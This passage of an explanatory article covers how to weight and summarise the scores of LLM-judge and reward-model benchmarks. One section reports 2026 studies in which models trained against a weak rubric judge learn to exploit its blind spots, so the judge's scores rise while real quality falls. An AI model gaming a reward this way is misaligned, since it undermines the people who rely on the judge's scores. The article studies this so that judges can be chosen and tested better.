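| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.4% |
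| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 49.1% |

The new ranking could easily change, because it depends on a lead of two responses out of ten on the label-flip test. Giving half the weight to such a small test makes the average much more sensitive to chance.

Benchmarks for reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from them, involve similar choices. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, and uses several kinds of weight in one score:

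- Within most sections, every prompt counts equally.
- In the reasoning section, math and code count equally, although there are 447 math prompts and 984 code prompts. Each math prompt therefore counts 2.2 times as much as a code prompt.
- A section of older test sets has more than 17,000 prompts, but each of its four sets counts equally, whether it has 221 prompts or 9,000.
- That section has half the weight of each of the others in the final score, because its data is noisy and its tasks are not clearly defined.

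The older test sets can decide a ranking even at half weight. RM-Mistral-7B beat StableLM 2 12B by 79.3 to 77.4 because it scored 75.3 on the older sets, while StableLM 2 scored 48.4. Without those sets, StableLM 2 would lead by 81.0 to 79.8.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, simplified the formula. Their final score is the plain average over six domains, whatever their size. Two general-purpose models that they tested as judges show the effect:

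| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average, every domain equal | | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Average, every prompt equal | | 80.4 | 81.1 |

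Claude Opus 4 is better in four of the six domains and would lead slightly if every prompt counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads under the official rule because its two large advantages are in small domains, where each prompt counts more. For example, a prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one about focus.

Neither average is more correct in general. The number of prompts in a domain partly reflects how many good ones the researchers could find and check, so weighting by prompt would give more weight to domains where good prompts were easier to find and check. Weighting by domain makes the average depend on how the prompts are divided into domains. If Malik and colleagues had combined math and precise instructions into one domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead would have been much smaller.

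### Weights by severity

A more direct approach is to give serious errors more weight. *ACES* (2022) does this for translation metrics, the programs that grade machine translations. Each test item contains a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric should give the good one a higher score. The result for each category runs from −1, if the metric is always wrong, to +1, if it is always right. The final score adds up ten categories with these weights:

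| Weight | Categories |
|---|---|
| 5 | Added content, omitted content, mistranslation, overtranslation (too specific), undertranslation (too vague) |
| 1 | Text left untranslated, text translated that should not be, errors that require real-world knowledge, wrong language |
| 0.1 | Punctuation |

*ACES* takes the three values from Freitag and colleagues (2021), who recommend them for major errors, minor errors and punctuation under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for annotating translation errors. Wang and colleagues took their translation criteria, accuracy and fluency, from MQM, but did not weight errors by severity.

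Without category weights, each category would count toward the average in proportion to its number of examples. Mistranslations account for about 24,500 of the 36,500 examples, so they would make up about two-thirds of the average.

The weights have a large effect on the ranking. KG-BERTScore had the highest ACES score of 24 metrics, with 17.28 points, followed by a version of Google's MetricX with 17.17. In a plain average over the ten categories, MetricX comes first with 0.64 and KG-BERTScore is twelfth with 0.46. One reason is that KG-BERTScore gave the correct translation the higher score in only 27% of the cases where the other version left text untranslated. That category has 10% of the weight in a plain average but only about 3% in the ACES score.

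The weights reflect more than severity, though. *ACES* classes untranslated text and the wrong language as minor errors because people and simple tools can spot them easily. But a sentence in the wrong language may be useless to a user who has no such tool. Errors that require real-world knowledge also count as minor, because metrics in 2022 were not expected to have such knowledge and a high weight would have penalized them too much. This assumption goes out of date as the technology improves, but *Remedy* (2025), which presents a newer translation metric, still uses the same weights.

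*ACES* advises against using this score to make strong claims about which metric is best. It recommends the score for spotting changes quickly before looking more closely at the categories.

### Level and severity

The main objection to the DHP rule is that levels are based on the size of the edited unit, not on how much harm the edit does. In the summary of the bridge closure, changing "six months" to "six years" alters only one word but misleads readers, which is worse than wasting their time by repeating a whole sentence in different words.

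The levels also cover different kinds of errors in different tasks. In question answering, a sentence-level error is a completely wrong answer. In summaries, sentence-level errors are shuffled or repeated sentences, which may do little or no harm. Equal weights therefore give a third of the total to the most blatant errors in one task and to some of the mildest in another.

Errors of the same size can also differ in severity. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared human and LLM ratings of picture descriptions with errors such as a wrong age, gender or color, each of which can come from changing one word. When people could also see the picture, they rated descriptions with a wrong color about 20 points lower than those with a wrong age, and descriptions with a wrong gender about 28 points lower. GPT-4o rated wrong colors about the same as wrong ages, and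 wrong genders only 9 points lower. Testers who want severity weights should therefore get them from people, since the test may need to check how well a model judges severity.

The expert survey for the DHP benchmark did not ask how serious each kind of damage is, so the benchmark does not include that information. The ratings that Sai and colleagues collected for their tests of older metrics are closer to what a tester would need. Even those would not suit everyone, because a wrong dose in a medical record matters more than a wrong name in a film review.

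Severity weights would not solve the problem of unlimited scores either. If invented names and wrong answers had a weight of 5 and all other damage a weight of 1, judge A would still lead judge B, by 4.70 to 4.33. Judge A does worst on invented names, but its score of 13.0 on wrong answers also counts five times. Capping every score at 3 would put judge B ahead, by 2.76 to 2.17.

Equal weights for the three levels are simple, and anyone can check them. They don't require a survey, and testers can fix them before seeing any results, which makes it harder to favor a particular judge. The OECD regards all weights as value judgments and accepts an index without objectively correct weights as long as its makers are open about how they built it. The OECD also points out that equal weights can hide the lack of any evidence for them.

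This defense is adequate for summaries and stories, where the rule changes nothing, and for translation, where it changes little. It is weak for question answering, the one task where the rule has a large effect, because there is no good reason to give a completely wrong answer four times the weight of an invented name. A second, subtler sentence-level test, such as one that contradicts part of the answer, would have helped.

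To be open about the weighting rule, testers should also show how it affects the ranking. The OECD recommends recalculating an index with other plausible weights and reporting how the ranking changes. For two judges, a tester can report the weight at which their order reverses, which for judges A and B is 20% on wrong answers. Readers who would give wrong answers less weight than that would choose B, and the rest would choose A.

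## Choosing a summary to fit the use of the judge

The average and the minimum are more closely related than they look. Suppose a tester may give the P perturbation types any weights that add up to 1, and looks for the weights that make a judge's average as low as possible. Moving weight from a higher score to the lowest one always brings the average down, so the search ends with all the weight on the lowest score:

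lowest possible weighted average = min(D₁, D₂, …, D_P)

Statisticians call these the least favorable weights. For judges A and B, they match the result of Nash averaging, which put all the weight on minor invented names.

A weighted average therefore suits a user who knows which errors the judge will encounter, while the minimum suits one who knows nothing about them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example of the second situation. It groups patients by which tests they have had, so the size of each group depends on what doctors ordered when the data were collected. Doctors' ordering habits may change, so the model is trained for the least favorable mix of groups.

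### Expected loss

What a user knows about the errors can go into a formula for the harm that a judge's misses will cause:

expected loss = f₁c₁m₁ + f₂c₂m₂ + … + f_P c_P m_P

Here f is the number of errors of a type, c is the cost of missing one, and m is the judge's miss rate (1 minus its detection rate). In a hypothetical example, a publisher compares two judges on texts that contain 90 typos and 10 invented names. Missing a name costs 20 times as much as missing a typo.

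| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Typos detected | 95% | 70% |
| Invented names detected | 40% | 70% |
| Typos missed, out of 90 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Names missed, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Total errors missed | 10.5 | 30 |
| Expected loss | 124.5 | 87 |

Judge X misses about a third as many errors as judge Y, but the errors Y misses do less harm in total. Y is the better choice whenever missing an error in a name does more than 7.5 times as much harm as missing a typo.

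If the publisher knows how often each type of error occurs and the loss from missing one, the judge with the lowest expected loss is the one with the highest average detection rate, with each type weighted by frequency times loss. A plain average is guaranteed to pick that judge only if the weights are the same for every type.

If the publisher knows the costs but not the mix of error types, the worst case is a batch containing only the type whose cost times miss rate is highest. For both judges that type is invented names, and 100 of them would cost 1,200 with judge X and 600 with judge Y. The same calculation applies if someone who wants to get errors past the judge chooses the mix.

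The error type with the lowest detection rate may not be the one that does the most harm. Suppose a judge misses half of all repeated sentences and 2% of wrong drug doses, and that each missed repetition does 1 unit of harm while each missed wrong dose does 1,000. The average harm is then 0.5 per repeated sentence and 20 per wrong dose, so wrong doses are the worst case even though the judge detects them more reliably. Ranking judges by their lowest detection rate treats all misses as equally harmful.

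Discernment scores cannot replace miss rates in the formula. Two of the judges compared earlier both had a D of about 1.2, although one missed 40 of 100 damaged texts and the other missed 95. If there were 100 invented names and each one missed cost 20, the first judge's misses would cost 800 and the second's 1,900. A user could calculate the miss rates from the grades that Wang and colleagues collected, but would have to supply the frequencies and costs.

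### Between the average and the minimum

Users often know something about the mix, but not enough to set exact weights. Several summaries fall between the two extremes:

| Summary | Judge A | Judge B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.67 | 4.33 | How the total is spread over the types |
| Median | 3.0 | 4.0 | How far the other scores are from the middle one |
| Share of types passed | 7/9 | 9/9 | How far each score is from the pass mark |
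| Mean of the worst third | 0.8 | 3.0 | The six highest scores |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 2.0 | Every score except the lowest |

The median is the middle of the nine scores when they are in order. A single very high score can't inflate it, so judge A's 13.0 raises it no more than a 4 would. But the median can also hide failures, because a judge could score 0 on four of the nine error types and still have a passing median.

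The share of types passed is easy to explain, but a judge that just misses the pass mark on a type counts the same as one that prefers the damaged text. The share also rises with the number of texts, because D rises with it. The share is 100% exactly when the minimum score passes.

With nine error types, the mean of the worst third is the lowest weighted average a judge can get when no type has more than a third of the total weight. The least favorable weights put a third on each of the three lowest scores. If the scores are detection rates, this mean is the lowest share of errors the judge would catch in any mix where no type makes up more than a third of the errors. Lowering the limit to a ninth gives the plain average, and removing it gives the minimum.

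*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), a paper on fairness in classifiers, applies the same idea to individual examples when nobody knows the groups in advance. The average loss over the worst third of the examples is at least as high as the average loss of any group that contains a third or more of them. This bound is less useful for a judge's hits and misses, because if the judge misses more than a third of the texts, the worst third consists entirely of misses and the guaranteed detection rate is 0%.

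The mean of the worst third is also less affected by random error than the minimum. If nine scores vary independently around the same true value, the lowest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the mean of the lowest three about 1.0.

### Ranking models on a fixed benchmark

When a judge grades several models' answers to a fixed set of questions, the tester can estimate how often each kind of error occurs by having people label the errors in a sample of the answers. The tester can then weight the judge's detection rates by those frequencies.

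A judge with a good weighted average can still rank models unfairly, because different models make different errors. Suppose models A and B each make 100 errors. A makes 80 typos and invents 20 names, while B makes 20 typos and invents 80 names. A judge that detects 90% of typos and 30% of invented names will find 78 errors in A's answers and 42 in B's, so B will look much better. A judge that detects 60% of both types will find 60 errors in each model's answers. Both judges average 60%, whether over the two types or over all 200 errors, but only the second gives the models equal error counts. For ranking, the tester should therefore also report how much the detection rate varies between the types of error on which the models differ.

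A summary that suits ranking may not suit other tasks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But when it picked the best of the four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have brought.

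Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge can recognize this without being able to tell the four answers to a prompt apart. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, the judge achieved 21% of the possible improvement when it scored the answers separately and 61% when it compared them directly. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can still be appropriate for comparing models over many prompts.

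Perturbation tests are closer to the task of picking an answer because they compare each text with a damaged copy of itself. But real candidate answers may differ less than a text and its damaged copy do, or may differ in other ways.

### Training a model against the judge

The mix of errors changes during training because the model learns to do whatever raises the judge's score, including making errors the judge misses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the effect of the judge's biases, and random noise. Exploitation occurs when training increases the effect of the biases while true quality stagnates or falls.

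Suppose a judge detects 95% of errors of each of eight kinds and 20% of a ninth. Its average detection rate is 87%, which is the share of errors it will catch if all nine kinds are equally common. If training removes the first eight kinds and leaves the ninth, the judge will catch only 20% of the remaining errors. A judge that detects 80% of every kind has a lower average but would be safer to train against.

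Two studies from 2026 show a gap opening up between the training judge's scores and those of better judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but had no influence on the training. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and counted how many of them the whole panel rejected:

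| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria when judging answers the model gave before this training. That average did not show how the judge would perform once a model had trained against it, though it might have seemed good enough.

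*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. A judge that was merely too generous by a constant amount could not produce this pattern. The two studies are not fully independent, since both involve Scale AI researchers and use the same weak judge. The stronger judges can also make mistakes.

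The minimum is a cautious guide to what happens in training, because a model may not move all its errors to the type the judge handles worst. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made, and found that the proportions barely changed during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied each flaw's frequency in the untrained model's answers by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The flaw the model exploited first had the highest product in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Frequency therefore matters at the start of training, as it does in the expected-loss formula. But training changes the frequencies, so a tester who relies on them has to keep measuring them.

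Developers can also vary the weights during training so that the model has no fixed target. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions, but it did not stop the decline.

### Screening for rare but costly failures

If one kind of error does nearly all the harm, its own detection rate matters more than any summary across error types. Suppose a judge screens medical records, 100 of which contain a wrong dose. If it detects 93% of the wrong doses, it misses 7. If that rate fell to 63%, it would miss 37, but a plain average over nine error types would fall by only 3.3 points.

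The tester should choose the number of test cases for each type of error based on how much harm that error does, rather than how common it is. The hospital study by Ghafouri included 18 tenfold dose errors. Even if a judge caught all 18, its true miss rate could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need 299 cases without a miss.

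False alarms also matter when errors are rare. If the judge in this example also flags 2% of the records with a correct dose, it will raise 1,998 false alarms and 93 correct ones. Fewer than one flag in 20 will be real, and reviewers may start to ignore them all. The expected loss should therefore include a term for false alarms, which a tester can estimate from harmless edits or undamaged texts.

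Passing doubtful cases to a second LLM judge may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with models that return only probabilities for the permitted verdicts and pass uncertain cases to an LLM judge. On data from seven benchmarks with human judgments, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points better than the best single judge, even with ideal settings for when to pass a case on, mainly because both kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. A different kind of check may add more, as the rule-based checker did in Ghafouri's study.

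### Leaving out irrelevant types

A strict worst-case rule can reject a useful judge because of an error that hardly matters. Suppose a judge detects 90% of typos, 60% of invented names and 10% of double spaces. Its worst-case score is 10%, although few publishers would reject it for missing double spaces. A longer list of error types is more likely to include an unimportant one that the judge often misses.

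Sagawa and colleagues discuss the same problem in training. Preparing a model for too wide a range of conditions can make it "overly pessimistic", because the model gives up performance to guard against unlikely cases. They use prior knowledge to decide which groups to include.

Testers of judges can likewise leave out an error type if it cannot occur in the texts the judge will see, if another program reliably catches it, or if missing it does almost no harm. A publisher whose software removes double spaces can leave out that type, which raises the judge's minimum score to 60%.

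Limiting an error type's share of the errors is less drastic than removing the type. If double spaces sometimes get through but never make up more than 5% of the errors, the worst mix is 5% double spaces and 95% invented names. The judge catches 10% of double spaces and 60% of invented names, so it would catch 57.5% of the errors in that mix.

Testers should decide which types of error to leave out, and write down their reasons, before they see any scores. Otherwise they could drop whichever type their preferred judge fails on. Leaving a type out is harder to justify when the judge is used to train a model, because the model may learn to make errors that were absent from its earlier answers.

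### Separate gates and declared losses

After choosing a summary, a user still has to decide whether the judge is good enough. Usami and colleagues, whose test with identical answers appeared earlier, propose a set of separate requirements, or gates, for this decision. They want a judge to come with documentation of what it can do, like the datasheets that describe datasets. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites their work under an earlier subtitle, "A Psychometric Datasheet for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation", where "psychometric" refers to the science of measuring mental abilities and traits.

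Their judges compare two answers and may declare a tie. To pass, a judge must meet three requirements:

- At most 1% of its outputs are invalid.
- It prefers one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time.
- It chooses the better of two different answers at least 75% of the time, with ties and invalid outputs counting as failures.

For the second and third requirements, the observed rate must exceed the threshold by a margin that allows for chance. Usami and colleagues used 102 items from RewardBench 2 and two sets of instructions. The neutral instructions are to choose the better answer, and the strict instructions are to declare a tie unless one answer has a material advantage.

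| Judge | Instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer (lower limit) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% (77.9%) | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% (53.9%) | No |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% (83.3%) | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% (74.5%) | No |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 90.7% (86.8%) | Yes |
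| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 of 102 | 89.7% (85.8%) | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% (85.3%) | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% (82.4%) | Yes |

With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b failed because 2 preferences in 102 are compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. This failure does not show that its true rate is above 5%. Devstral Small 2 did not reach the other two gates because 34% of its outputs were in the wrong format.

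The thresholds are working rules that suit some applications better than others. Usami and colleagues therefore ask users to state how serious each kind of failure would be for them. They combine this with the rates of wrong choices, ties, invalid outputs and preferences between identical answers to calculate an expected loss.

In their results for Qwen2.5-32B over 204 comparisons, the neutral version made 35 wrong choices and declared 1 tie, while the strict version made 16 wrong choices, declared 67 ties and gave 1 invalid output. If an invalid output counts as a wrong choice, the strict version has the lower loss whenever a tie counts as less than about 27% of a wrong choice. The strict version failed its gate, but it would be better for a user who can easily send ties to a person. For Qwen3.6-35B, the neutral version is better however ties are weighted, because the strict version made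 more wrong choices and declared more ties.

A judge can pass a gate on overall results and still be weak in one area. A Qwen3.5-35B judge passed on 485 further items with both sets of instructions. With the strict instructions, it chose the better answer 79.7% of the time overall but only 37.7% on precise instruction following. A user who cares about that area needs a separate gate for it. Nobody has yet shown that choosing judges this way reduces losses in real use.

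### A stress test before deployment

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, ask whether a user can reject a judge for a particular task before using it. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input and measure the judge's accuracy. If accuracy does not fall, they suspect that the judge was not using the input properly.

The judge was GPT-5-mini, with 20 worked examples in its prompt. It classified texts by sentiment and predicted outcomes from tables of data, such as medical measurements. The researchers added noise to the texts through dropped words, typos and similar damage, and to the tables by randomly changing the numbers. They ran the judge five times at each noise level, fitted a straight line to the results, and tested whether it sloped downward.

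Accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 table classification tasks. Performance also fell significantly on 5 of 21 tasks that involved predicting a number from a table. Some of the 49 declines may be false positives. Each task was tested for a decline under two kinds of noise, so about 14 of the 138 could have shown a significant decline by chance even if noise had no effect.

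If noise doesn't significantly change a judge's accuracy, that is a reason to look more closely but weak grounds for rejecting the judge. Median accuracy on clean data was 61.8% for the tasks where noise made no significant difference and 69.1% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The judge may also have been guessing before the noise was added, or the noise may have affected numbers that were irrelevant to the answer.

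Passing the test is also limited evidence. Khomiakov and Frellsen point out that a pass applies only to the kinds of noise they tested. They mixed several kinds of damage in each text, so the slope is also a form of average, and a judge could pass while ignoring one kind of damage. As with D, enough repetitions would make even a tiny decline statistically significant.

### How far to trust a single verdict

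A judge that is good enough overall will still get some cases wrong, and it would help to know which. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of error for each verdict by a panel of LLM judges that choose between two answers by majority vote. The method needs no correct answers. It combines up to three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole has no clear preference.
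- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence does not match what the other judges' responses would predict.
- The verdict is sensitive to changes in the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions.

The method ranks each sign against other cases from the same benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the ranks z₁, z₂ and z₃ as follows:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

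One very high rank is enough to produce a high risk score. In one Chatbot Arena case, all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. The first two ranks were moderate (0.65 and 0.48), but the third was close to 1 because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. The risk score was 0.97, so the case would have gone to a person for review.

Ba and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 judges. On average, the panels were wrong in 27% of all cases and 14.7% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best of four simpler methods, which measures only how undecided the panel is, lowered the error rate to 17.4%, so most of the improvement doesn't require the more complex score. The more complex score had its clearest advantage when at least 80% of the judges agreed, because simpler measures of disagreement tend to treat those cases as safe.

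The risk score is relative, so even a poor panel will always have half its verdicts ranked as safer. On Chatbot Arena, 19.5% of the verdicts in the safer half were wrong. The method can also miss an error if all the judges make it confidently and repeat it when the order or instructions change. A shared blind spot could produce this pattern, but a test with deliberately damaged texts can reveal it.
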